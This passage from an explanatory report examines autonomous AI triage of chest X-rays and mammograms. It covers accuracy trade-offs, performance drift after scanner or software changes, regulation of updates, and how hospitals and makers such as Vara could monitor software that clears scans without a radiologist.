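Moving from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 15 more normal X-rays for each extra miss, but moving on to 98.0% clears only about three more for each extra miss. One of the X-rays that the software wrongly cleared at 98.0%, but not at 99.0%, showed a tumour in a 67-year-old woman. The tumour resembled a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist had reported it, and the woman was sent for a CT scan.

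The studies that Nash and colleagues cite show the same trade-off, with specificity of only 28% to 67% at sensitivities above 99%.

In a Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tested Lunit's software on 1,670 X-rays from two hospitals. They compared a conservative setting with the looser one Lunit recommends for detecting disease.

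| | Conservative setting | Maker's setting |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays cleared | 314 | 753 |
| Reduction in X-rays to read | 15% | 36% |
| Cleared despite a clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| Cleared despite an urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Cleared despite a critical finding | 0 | 0 |

About one in 79 of the 314 X-rays cleared at the conservative setting had an urgent finding, compared with one in 18 of the 439 additional X-rays cleared at the maker's setting. As with mammograms, the average risk across all cleared X-rays understates the risk for those added at the maker's setting.

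Three of the four urgent findings missed at the conservative setting were minor or doubtful, and one of these proved to be a harmless lymph node. The fourth was a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The software scores only ten kinds of abnormality and checks for widening in the middle of the chest only above that level, which may be why it missed the mass. Schalekamp and colleagues expect radiologists to save less than 15% of their time, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read.

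The choice of patients affects how much work AI saves even more than the choice of setting. ChestLink correctly cleared 7.8% of X-rays in Danish hospitals and 17.7% in Finnish primary care, while its maker reports about 80% for workplace checks in Vilnius. It saves the most work on people without symptoms and much less on patients whose doctors are worried about them.

### What counts as normal?

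Results differ between studies partly because researchers define "normal" differently. In Oulu, ChestLink cleared 156 X-rays on which the original radiologist had reported a finding. Two other radiologists reviewed them and dismissed 147 of the findings, which included healed rib fractures and slight scarring around the lungs. Without this review, ChestLink's sensitivity would have been about 97% instead of 99.8%.

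The two radiologists may have been right, since a healed rib needs no treatment. But they also dismissed anything visible only from the side, because the software did not yet analyse side views. They did not re-examine X-rays that both ChestLink and the original radiologist had called normal, so they would not have found any disease that both had missed.

The Dutch results allow a comparison of two definitions of "normal". Of the 1,670 X-rays, 479 were completely normal and another 332 had only clinically unimportant findings, such as a medical device or wear in the spine. If only the completely normal X-rays count as normal, the conservative setting had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 53%. If the other 332 also count, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 37%, even though the software cleared the same X-rays.

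Nash and colleagues point out that what counts as a normal X-ray also depends on the patient. An X-ray that is normal for an elderly person with chronic lung disease might be alarming in a healthy 25-year-old. They want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition of "normal", and manufacturers to disclose the one they used to develop and test their software.

An X-ray can fail to show a lung cancer, so a better definition would not help a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. The software could correctly call the image normal and still falsely reassure the family doctor. A radiologist who has read the doctor's request can recommend a CT scan.

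A hospital could reduce this risk by sending an X-ray to a radiologist whenever the request mentions weight loss, coughing up blood or another warning sign, whatever the software's score. It could also word the automatic report as "no abnormality visible on this X-ray", so that a doctor is less likely to read it as an all-clear for the patient. Workplace checks need fewer such precautions, because most people who attend feel well.

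### A review that calls the software ready

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is ready to sort chest X-rays in clinical practice. The researchers pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%, with 42% of X-rays cleared. But they rate the certainty of this evidence as low, and the true specificity could plausibly be from 53% to 99.7%.

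These averages combine very different results. In one Indian study of about a million X-rays, software cleared 99.8% but missed a third of the abnormal ones. The review relies most on a Moscow study of 575,549 preventive X-rays, which Vasilev also led. According to the review, the software cleared 54.8% of these X-rays, missed 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms.

No reader, human or machine, is likely to go through half a million X-rays without a single false alarm. The figures would make sense if the researchers assumed that every X-ray the software flagged was abnormal. That would also explain why 45% of people attending preventive checks appear to have had an abnormality, when the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%.

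The review also misreports other studies. It says ChestLink cleared 28% of the Danish X-rays, but 28% was the share of normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared. The sensitivity and specificity that the review gives for the Dutch study don't match the original paper at either setting.

The Moscow study is still useful because it took place in routine practice, and only about one in 1,100 cleared X-rays had an abnormality that the software was known to have missed. In the review's own analysis, the software did better in the general population than in hospitals, where average sensitivity was 96.2% and specificity 70%. These findings support clearing the X-rays of people without symptoms, but they don't show that hospitals can safely do the same with patients who are ill.

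### Is a chest X-ray like a blood count?

Two chest radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania, Saurabh Jha and Warren Gefter, debated autonomous reporting at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2025. Jha argued that the chest X-ray has become a "data point", like a white blood cell count, which no pathologist repeats after a machine has done it.

Jha's main example was the portable X-ray, which staff take at a patient's bedside. Jha would have AI report only three things: where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether air has leaked into the space around a lung. Klenske reports in the meeting's *Daily Bulletin* that, according to Jha, doctors now order so many X-rays to check on procedures that reading them no longer takes a medical degree. Jha also thinks there is little point in using AI if a radiologist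 has to check every result.

Comparing AI-reported chest X-rays to automated blood counts works well when the doctor has a specific question, such as whether a feeding tube is in the right place, but badly for a smoker with a cough, whose doctor doesn't know what the X-ray might show. Blood counts also aren't fully automatic, because laboratories set their machines to flag unusual samples, which a person then examines under a microscope. The comparison therefore supports autonomous triage more than it supports removing people altogether.

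ChestLink also can't do the job Jha describes, because it doesn't report portable X-rays. A patient with several tubes will rarely have a normal X-ray, so software that only clears normal ones would be little use at the bedside. Automating those X-rays would require software that reports abnormalities on its own. Audience members warned that training it to recognise every tube and device, and to tell when one is misplaced or broken, would be an enormous task.

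Gefter called total autonomy "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future" and wants AI to draft reports for radiologists to check. AuntMinnie reports that some AI drafts have described a hip replacement on a chest X-ray or compared the X-ray with earlier scans that didn't exist. An earlier study led by Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford found unsupported statements in up to 20% of AI-written reports. Hong, who judged the debate and took neither side, expects developers to solve the problem soon. These errors are a good reason not to let software write every report, but a weaker objection to ChestLink, which reports only that an X-ray is normal.

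Gefter agreed that AI does well at identifying normal chest X-rays, and suggested that it could read those it was certain about and pass the rest to radiologists. Jha wants radiologists to remain responsible for quality control. The two mainly disagree about abnormal X-rays. An informal poll of the audience suggested that wide-ranging autonomy could be 20 years away, but it may come sooner given how quickly general-purpose models improved in 2026. Public acceptance could take longer than the technology. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

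### Tuberculosis screening

Gefter made another exception for tuberculosis screening in poor areas where the disease is common, saying that the benefits there clearly outweigh the risks. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already accepted software in place of human readers for this purpose in 2021. Its recommendation is conditional, covers people aged 15 and over, and is based on evidence that the WHO rated as low-certainty.

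The software gives each X-ray a score for signs of tuberculosis. People whose X-rays score above a threshold then give a sample of sputum, the mucus they cough up, and a laboratory tests it for the DNA of the bacterium that causes the disease. Doctors normally wait for this result before starting treatment, so the score determines only who gets the test.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, using software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The software flags 90 people with the disease and 2,970 without it. If doctors treated everyone it flagged, 33 people would take drugs unnecessarily for months for each patient who needed them. If everyone flagged has a sputum test first, most of those without the disease only have to give a sample and wait for the result, and the programme needs 3,060 tests instead of 10,000. Software that is too inaccurate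 to make a final diagnosis can therefore still be useful for choosing whom to test.

The ten people with tuberculosis whom the software clears never take the test, so it can't detect their disease. A programme that can afford more tests can lower the software's threshold. If that raised sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 50%, the programme would find up to five more patients and need 1,985 more tests, or about 400 for each extra patient. Health officials can weigh the cost of those tests against other ways of finding cases.

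The sputum test also makes the software easier to evaluate. A programme can test a sample of the people the software cleared and see how many have the disease. Sputum tests miss some cases too, but they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the X-ray. Researchers testing ChestLink have to rely on radiologists, who often disagree about what is normal.

Where programmes lack radiologists, the alternative to having software read the X-rays is often that nobody reads them. Even where radiologists are available, they may add little to the best software, as tests of CoDoC in Bangladesh suggested.

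Vasilev and colleagues include a study of 1.3 million X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, where software separated normal X-rays from those with any abnormality. The software classed 71.5% of the X-rays as normal and missed 749 of the 19,632 abnormal ones (3.8%).

Software that looks only for tuberculosis can leave a sick person undiagnosed. Someone with a cough may have lung cancer or heart failure, get a low tuberculosis score and go home reassured. If the score is high and the sputum test is negative, screening staff know that something on the X-ray needs explaining, but they must have a doctor to refer the patient to.

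## What happens when the scanners, the patients or the software change?

Between 2016 and 2019, the breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines. The upgrade made little difference to the people reading the mammograms. But when researchers later ran the same version of a commercial AI called Mia on images from before and after the upgrade, it flagged about three times as many women for recall after the upgrade as before.

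| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Women the AI would have recalled, by month | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| Women the first human reader wanted to recall, by month | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The jump came on a different date for each machine. The researchers traced it to a new software version, using the version recorded in the data stored with each image. The new version probably made the images look slightly different. All five machines were the same make and model, so a rule that only let the AI score images from approved machine models wouldn't have helped.

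Even at the start, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at its maker's usual threshold, while the service actually recalled 5%. Mia's rate was so high because nobody had tested it on images from this scanner model. The maker fixed both problems by setting one threshold for images taken before the upgrade (0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1) and a higher one for images taken after it (0.43). This lowered Mia's recall rate to 13%, which was still more than twice the first reader's. Mia also found more of the 303 cancers than the first reader did, 277 compared with 261.

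The maker needed mammograms with known outcomes to set the thresholds, including 200 from women with cancer. There were too few cancers from after the upgrade, so the researchers supplied another 35. Grampian finds about eight cancers per 1,000 women screened, so finding 35 takes nearly three months. No patient was harmed, because the work used old mammograms, but a service using the AI live would have had to wait to find those cancers or manage without them.

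### When drift looks like an improvement

A change that lowers the AI's scores is more dangerous than one that causes a sudden rise in false alarms, which is hard to overlook. When scores fall, fewer patients are recalled, which looks like an improvement, but the AI misses more cancers.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they compared three machines in a Swiss screening programme (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). They ran one commercial AI, which scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations. They identified cancers from the programme's results and a registry of everyone diagnosed with cancer in the region.

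| Machine | Typical (median) score | Women flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Best threshold for this machine | Cancers flagged at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 27 of 35 |

With a shared threshold, the AI flagged very few women screened on the Philips machine and missed a third of the cancers. According to an executive at the AI's maker, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A radiologist used to the Siemens scores could also easily misread the Philips ones. The typical cancer that screening found on the Philips machine scored 28, below the best threshold for Siemens.

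The "best" threshold here is the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Because so few of the women had cancer, this treats one missed cancer as equal to about 173 false alarms. Separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more cancers overall. Blum and colleagues still consider the results on the Philips machine poor and suggest that some machines may have to be used without AI. With only 35 cancers, the remaining gap between the machines could be due to chance.

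Moving the threshold works only if the AI still gives cancers higher scores than healthy breasts. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's AI read mammograms at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold using mammograms from around 2016. At that threshold, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older mammograms, so it still ranked cancers above healthy breasts just as well, and only the threshold was wrong. New thresholds reduced its recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

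Newer machines were one likely cause. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those screened on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of patients had changed. The researchers had to choose the new thresholds based on recall rates, because it would take years to learn which women had cancers that everyone had missed. Matching the AI's recall rate to a target restores a manageable workload, but doesn't show that the AI is catching the same cancers as before.

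Changes in patients can have similar effects. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of a celebrity whose diagnosis prompts many more people to seek a test for the same condition. Most of these extra patients are probably healthy, so a larger share of the AI's positive results will be false alarms even if it reads each scan as well as before. Wealthier people moving into a poor area can also change which diseases a hospital sees.

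It is hard to say how often drift is serious. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. The review warns against treating this figure as the share of medical products that will get worse.

### What people notice, and what they don't

Some changes are easier for a person to recognise than for software. Suppose six women's mammograms in a row show a bright speck in the same place. A radiologist will suspect the machine, while software that scores each woman separately may flag all six. A radiologist puzzled by a shadow can also ask whether the patient has had surgery. People can also recognise that a disease is new. In early 2020, doctors in China described hazy patches on the lung scans of patients with a previously unknown viral pneumonia. AI trained before then might have marked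 the patches, but it couldn't have identified the disease as COVID-19.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, argues that people understand context, so they are more likely to notice when an AI result doesn't fit the patient. The societies also think the risk to patients is higher when AI works autonomously or keeps learning. This is professional judgement rather than an experimental result, but the human readers' results in Grampian stayed steady, which supports it.

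Human readers' recall rates can also drift. When New South Wales, Australia, replaced film mammograms with digital ones, recall among women attending for the first time rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. Nearly all of the additional recalls were false alarms. Among women who had attended before, recall fell slightly. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that first-round recall in Ireland rose from about 5.5% to 10% between 2000 and 2019. It also reports that recall is 10% to 12% in the United States, while European programmes generally aim for about 3% to 7%, so the same mammogram can lead to recall in one place but not another.

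Radiologists are also slow to learn from the cancers they miss, because they may not hear about one for years, if ever. In Grampian, readers meet to review interval cancers, but because of delays during the pandemic, they hadn't yet classified 70 of the 156 in the study.

Autonomous triage could also change how radiologists read X-rays. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal chest X-ray will lose confidence in calling one normal. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the worklist, although this would give up some of the time saved.

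In Grampian, the AI's results changed abruptly for every woman screened on an upgraded machine, whereas the recall rate in Ireland drifted up gradually over 19 years. But once someone has worked out the right threshold, the manufacturer can correct the AI in a day, which is faster than anyone can correct a team of radiologists.

### Three ways to adapt the software

| Method | What changes | Main benefit | Main risk |
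|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold at one site | Only the cut-off for flagging a scan | Quick to make and to reverse | Does little if the AI ranks scans badly |
| Periodic retraining | The AI, in a new version | Can learn to read new machines and diseases | May get wrong some scans it used to get right |
| Continuous learning | The AI, all the time | Follows local changes as they happen | No fixed version to test |

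A new threshold changes who gets called back. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recall seems to depend on the threshold and on how a programme settles disagreements, rather than on the algorithm. The Swiss results suggest that the effect also depends on the machine taking the images.

Retraining can do more, as a Norwegian study found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the software used in the Córdoba trial, on 117,709 past examinations. The new version had a revised design and more varied training data.

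| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening that got the top score, of 737 | 642 | 689 |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 1 to 7, of 737 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers that got the top score, of 200 | 90 | 89 |
| False alarms by radiologists that got the top score, of 3,071 | 774 | 963 |

The second row matters most for autonomous triage, because Córdoba's AI cleared mammograms that scored 1 to 7. If the Norwegian programme had done the same, the update would have cleared about as many mammograms as before, while reducing the cancers radiologists had found among them from 0.40 to 0.12 per 1,000. That is a large improvement, but all the images came from one type of Siemens machine at two centres.

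Scores changed in both directions, which the totals don't show. With the new version, 58 screen-detected cancers that had scored lower before got the top score, but 11 others lost it. Both radiologists had considered three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious. Among interval cancers, 23 moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it. Larsen and colleagues found no obvious reason why the new version gave more screen-detected cancers the top score, and were surprised that it lowered the scores of others.

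### Updates that users can't follow

Hatherley calls this problem "update opacity". It occurs when even experts can't tell why a new version gives a different answer from the old one for the same input. A radiologist who has spent a year learning when to trust the AI may find that some of those lessons no longer apply. Even an update that improves the AI can therefore make results worse for a while. Hatherley cites experiments in which the accuracy of people working with AI dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as they learned how the new version behaved.

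Doctors also change their minds, often without telling colleagues why, but Hatherley argues that they differ from software in three ways. A colleague can ask a doctor for reasons, small changes rarely alter a doctor's judgement dramatically, and one doctor affects far fewer patients than software does. The last point is the most convincing. Asking for reasons helps less when the change is gradual. For example, an Irish radiologist in 2019 would probably have struggled to explain why first-round recall had nearly doubled since 2000.

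Hatherley considers explanations that compare the two versions, and "update cards" that list what has changed. The first may give a plausible story instead of the real reason, and the second may be too general to help with a particular patient. A third option is to measure compatibility:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

If a top score counts as correct for a cancer, the Transpara update had a compatibility of 98% (631/642) for cancers found at screening, but only 73% (66/90) for interval cancers. A manufacturer could require high compatibility to reduce surprises for users, but might then have to reject a version that is more accurate overall.

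Update opacity is mainly a problem when there is a human in the loop. If the AI clears a mammogram by itself, no radiologist is relying on expectations of how it behaves. The hospital then needs to know whether the new version clears scans as safely as the old one.

### Software that never stops learning

That question is hardest to answer for adaptive systems, which keep changing in use. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) point out in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that one such system can change over time, and that copies of it at different hospitals can diverge as each learns from its own patients.

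Local learning could benefit patients who were rare in the original training data. But a system can also suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites earlier learning and performance suddenly drops. For example, a mammography AI that adapted to a hospital's new machines might get worse at reading images from the old ones still used in its mobile units. Adaptive systems can also pick up misleading patterns. A well-known program for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at low risk, because those in the data had survived more often after intensive treatment. A locked system can have the same fault, but testers have a chance to find it before release.

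If each hospital's copy of an AI system learns separately, one may keep improving while another stagnates, which may be unfair to patients. Regulators might also have to monitor every copy separately. One remedy is federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared system without sending their patients' data to each other. Every hospital then gets the same version, but Hatherley and Sparrow warn that this version may suit the largest group of patients best, or suit no group well. Keeping the copies identical can therefore harm patients whom local learning would have helped.

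Makers have begun to sell AI that can be partly adapted to local conditions. In an announcement carried by Imaging Technology News (2024), the Swiss company b-rayZ said it had received a European certificate for mammography AI that it can calibrate to each clinic. The announcement includes no figures on whether calibration makes the readings more accurate.

### How much review does a change need?

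If people have to approve every change, repairs take longer. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a month, and a machine upgrade raises the AI's recall rate from 11% to 31%. The AI will flag 200 more women each month while people review the new threshold. If the upgrade lowers the AI's scores instead, the AI will miss more cancers during the review. The clinic can limit the harm by switching the AI off in the meantime, if it has enough radiologists to take over.

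An unreviewed change weakens the evidence on which regulators approved the system, and even an ordinary update does this to some extent. For example, the MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024. A programme that buys the new version is relying partly on a trial of the old one.

Frequent changes make the problem much worse. To confirm that the risk among women the AI clears is below the threshold in the earlier example, a programme must follow about 8,400 of them. Grampian screened about 1,550 women a month. If an AI cleared 60% of them, it would take nine months to reach 8,400, and up to three more years for the missed cancers to appear. If the system changed every month, the programme would never have this evidence for any version.

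When the AI changes, its maker can get around this by running the new version on thousands of stored mammograms from women whose outcomes are known, as Larsen's team did. The maker can then learn within days which cancers the new version would miss. This doesn't work when the X-ray machine changes, because no stored images from the new machine exist yet. In that case, it is safer to let the AI score the new images in the background while people do all the reading, as in London.

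*High Time for Pathology AI*, which is about AI for tissue samples, recommends finding the cause of a problem before retraining and planning how to return to the previous version. In Grampian, for example, retraining might have hidden the problem, but the next machine upgrade could have brought it back.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, regulators can approve some changes before the maker has made them. Hatherley and Sparrow describe the FDA's 2019 proposal, under which makers would state how a system would change, the limits on those changes and how they would control the risks. Congress put the idea into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it intends, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the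 maker can release updates that follow it without filing a new application.

For a mammography AI, a plan might let the maker set a new threshold for each new type of machine. The plan could specify how many cancers the test must include and the lowest acceptable sensitivity, and require the maker to withhold any update that falls short. Regulators would review the plan once instead of every threshold. Changing the software's purpose, such as from assisting radiologists to clearing scans alone, would normally need a new application.

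The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A maker that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again. But under Article 43, if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15 also requires makers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased results influence the data the system later learns from. These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. Meanwhile, makers must follow the EU's medical device rules, which have their own requirements for approving significant changes.

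Advance approval seems a reasonable compromise for updates that a maker can foresee and test. But critics cited by Hatherley and Sparrow object that the FDA's original proposal included little about who would monitor the results, and even suggested that makers could do it themselves. Advance approval also deals only with deliberate changes to the AI, whereas in Grampian the hospital's machines changed and the AI stayed the same. A plan could have sped up the repair, but somebody still had to notice the problem or tell the AI's maker about the upgrade beforehand.

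### Would removing doctors dry up the training data?

Retraining requires scans labelled with correct answers. Radiologists' reports are a readily available source of labels, but the AI may have influenced them. Suppose a maker wants its next version to learn from 100 cancers that the current one missed. At the rates in the experiment by Taib's team, independent readers would label 71 of them correctly in their reports, while readers using the AI would label only 39 correctly. If the AI had cleared all 100 scans by itself, they would all be labelled "normal", and the next version would learn to repeat the mistake.

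In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that once AI is clearly better than doctors at a diagnosis, malpractice law will push hospitals to use it, and demand for doctors who can make that diagnosis will fall. Fewer people will then learn the skill, but developers will still need human experts to label new data, especially when a new kind of scanner arrives. The result could be a "diagnostic monoculture", in which nearly all the records come from the AI's own decisions. If the AI consistently makes the same mistake, nothing in the records will show a better answer.

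According to a short response published by Equitable Growth, this is probably not a problem for diagnosis, because doctors will still judge afterwards whether the AI was right. In breast screening that is largely true. A pathologist examines the biopsy, and a cancer registry records tumours that appear later, whether a radiologist or an AI read the mammogram. The British data used to test Google's AI included 2,001 cancers. The original screening found 876, another 336 appeared between screenings, and the next round found 789. The correct answer for more than half of these cancers therefore came from later events rather than the original reading.

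These outcomes aren't fully independent of the AI, however. Only women who are recalled have biopsies. If the AI clears a woman with a slow-growing cancer, and again three years later, the cancer will stay out of the records until it causes symptoms. A biopsy also can't show whether a cancer would ever have done harm, so training on biopsy results may reward software for overdiagnosis. And a registry doesn't record where on the mammogram the tumour was, so if developers want to teach the AI to locate tumours, someone who can read mammograms has to mark them.

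Froomkin and colleagues' argument is stronger for chest X-rays, because many findings have no definitive test and the "correct" answer is what experienced radiologists think. It is stronger still for grading a narrowed spine, because the grade is itself a radiologist's judgement. No registry could replace those judgements if hospitals stopped asking radiologists for them.

A hospital could keep collecting radiologists' judgements by having them read a random sample of the scans that the AI clears. How well this works depends on how common the AI's mistakes are. In the Danish test of ChestLink, one in 13 cleared X-rays was abnormal, so reading 1,000 of them would produce about 77 corrections. On ordinary mammograms in Córdoba, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 that the AI cleared, so reading 1,000 would probably produce none. Sampling is therefore most useful for chest X-rays,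 where outcome records are weakest, while hospitals have to check the AI's breast screening results mainly against biopsies and registries.

Froomkin and colleagues would go further and make a doctor's meaningful participation part of the legal standard of care, which they admit would be expensive. This requirement might not produce the data they want, because if doctors see the AI's answer before giving their own, their reports will repeat some of its mistakes. Having fewer radiologists read a sample of scans without the AI would cost less and provide better training data.

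## Who would notice if AI began to miss disease?

If a radiologist also reads every scan, a hospital can check its AI by comparing the two sets of results. Brady and colleagues describe this as a common way to monitor software that sorts scans, and say that users typically catch individual failures before anyone acts on them. If the AI clears scans by itself, the hospital has no second result to compare. Nash and colleagues warn that hospitals would also lose discrepancy audits, their usual reviews of reports that a later reading contradicts.

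Radiologists still read everything the AI flags, so they will soon notice if it starts flagging too many healthy people. But nobody reads the scans with cancers the AI misses, so those cancers are found only when patients fall ill or return for their next screening, sometimes years later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that about 70% of the cancers not found at the original screening were found only at the next round. Many were probably not visible at first, but a programme may have to wait until the next round for evidence of those that were missed.

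Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap, since people rarely report problems with medical devices, as Nash and colleagues point out.

### What Vara's certificate allows

Vara's autonomous triage, which received its European certificate in September 2026, raises this problem in breast screening. The AI may report only the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and radiologists read the rest. The certificate covers organised screening programmes but not women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

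Vara (2026) credits the certificate to its monitoring system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), as much as to the AI itself. ATMON sets the operating point at each site and then tracks several signals. The right-hand column below gives examples of problems each signal could reveal.

| What ATMON tracks | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Operating point | The site is clearing more mammograms than intended |
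| Mammography hardware | A new or upgraded machine is producing different-looking images |
| System health | Some images are not reaching the AI |
| Daily performance signals | The AI's scores have shifted |
| Cancer detection rate | The programme is finding fewer cancers than expected |
| Recall rate | The programme is calling back too many or too few women |

If a signal moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara compares this to an autopilot that returns control to the pilots for takeoff, landing and critical situations. But pilots stay in the cockpit, and their instruments show within seconds that a plane is losing height. No instrument shows that a cleared mammogram contained a cancer, so Vara has to infer missed cancers from the signals in the table.

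### What outsiders know about ATMON

Vara says it built ATMON on seven years of monitoring every case its AI has handled in clinical use. But the AI wasn't certified to clear mammograms by itself until September 2026. In March 2025 it pre-filled normal reports for a human reader, according to Grand Challenge's *Vara*, an entry in a register of medical AI products. Vara could therefore compare its AI's results with radiologists' decisions, which it can't do for mammograms that nobody reads.

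An outside body assessed the system for the certificate, though Vara hasn't said which one, as The Next Web reports. The main published study, PRAIM, which Vara funded, tested AI as an aid to double reading. In its announcements, Vara doesn't give the limits that trigger a return to full reading or say how many cancers the AI might miss before ATMON reacted. The certificate may still be sound, but outsiders can't yet judge how well the safeguard works.

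Vara could usefully run its AI and ATMON on old mammograms from before and after a known fault, such as the machine upgrades in Grampian, and count the cancers the AI would have cleared before ATMON raised the alarm. There is time to do this, since Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow" and says the certificate will make more research possible.

It also matters who runs the monitoring. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the reduction in workload as a setting the operator chooses, not a property of the technology. If Vara sets a site's operating point, it both influences how many mammograms go unread and reports whether that number is safe. The team that tested Google's AI in London considers independent monitoring platforms essential. So far, AI makers are supplying their own. Vara now offers ATMON to all its customers,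 and Lunit launched a monitoring service for its breast AI in November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026).

### Fast signals and slow ones

Some faults would be obvious within days, like the jump in the number of women flagged after the upgrades in Grampian. A fault that lowers scores can be just as obvious if somebody is monitoring the share of women flagged, which was very low on the Swiss programme's Philips machine. Neither pattern shows how many cancers the AI missed, but either is a good reason to pause and investigate.

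Smaller shifts are easily lost in ordinary variation. In London, the results of Google's AI varied substantially from week to week, which the researchers say makes drift hard to detect. After about two weeks, they reset its threshold, aiming to keep its recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. They could make that comparison only because people were reading every mammogram the AI read.

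A fault is even harder to find when it affects only one group of women. The London researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their two months of data from two screening services were not enough to check whether the AI worked equally well for different groups.

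The cancer detection rate is a weak signal that AI has begun to miss disease. Suppose a programme finds seven cancers per 1,000 women and its AI clears 60% of the mammograms. If missed cancers double from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 cleared mammograms, the programme finds only 0.3 fewer cancers per 1,000 women screened. It would need data on about 470,000 women to have an 80% chance of recognising that drop.

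### How many mammograms would someone have to re-read?

The more direct check, which both Nash and colleagues and Brady and colleagues suggest, is for radiologists to read a random sample of the scans that the AI has cleared. For rare misses, the number needed is approximately:

re-readings = (1.645 × √p0 + 0.84 × √p1)² / (p1 − p0)²

Here p0 is the old rate of missed cancers and p1 is the new one. The 1.645 limits false alarms to about 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. For a rise from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000, p0 is 0.0005 and p1 is 0.001, which gives about 16,000.

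A sample of that size should contain about eight missed cancers at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the programme raises the alarm at 13 or more, it will catch a real doubling about 81% of the time and raise a false alarm about 6% of the time.

The table shows how long this would take at a site the size of Grampian's and in a national programme with 250,000 screenings a month, the volume Vara says its software handles in Germany. The AI clears 60% of mammograms in both.

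| | Small site | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened each month | 1,550 | 250,000 |
| Mammograms cleared each month | 930 | 150,000 |
| Time to detect the rise by re-reading all of them | 17 months | 3 days |
| Time to detect it by re-reading one in ten | 14 years | About a month |
| Time to detect it from the cancer detection rate | 25 years | About 2 months |

The small site would have to re-read every cleared mammogram for nearly a year and a half, which defeats the purpose of clearing them. It could detect a much larger rise, such as a fivefold increase in misses to 2.5 per 1,000, with about 1,600 re-readings, or less than two months' worth.

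The national programme has time for the check, since 16,000 readings at 30 seconds each take about 133 hours. But if it repeated the test every month with the same alarm level, it would probably have at least one false alarm a year. A stricter level would reduce false alarms but delay real ones, and ATMON's limits must involve the same trade-off.

National totals can also hide a local fault. If misses double at a site that does 1% of the country's screening, the national rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.505 per 1,000. The faults in Grampian and Switzerland were both tied to particular machines. A national register could help by grouping results from all sites by machine and software version. In an example from Brady and colleagues, an AI that detects brain bleeding performs worse at one hospital, and registry data might show that the trouble is limited to a single CT scanner and started after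 a software upgrade.

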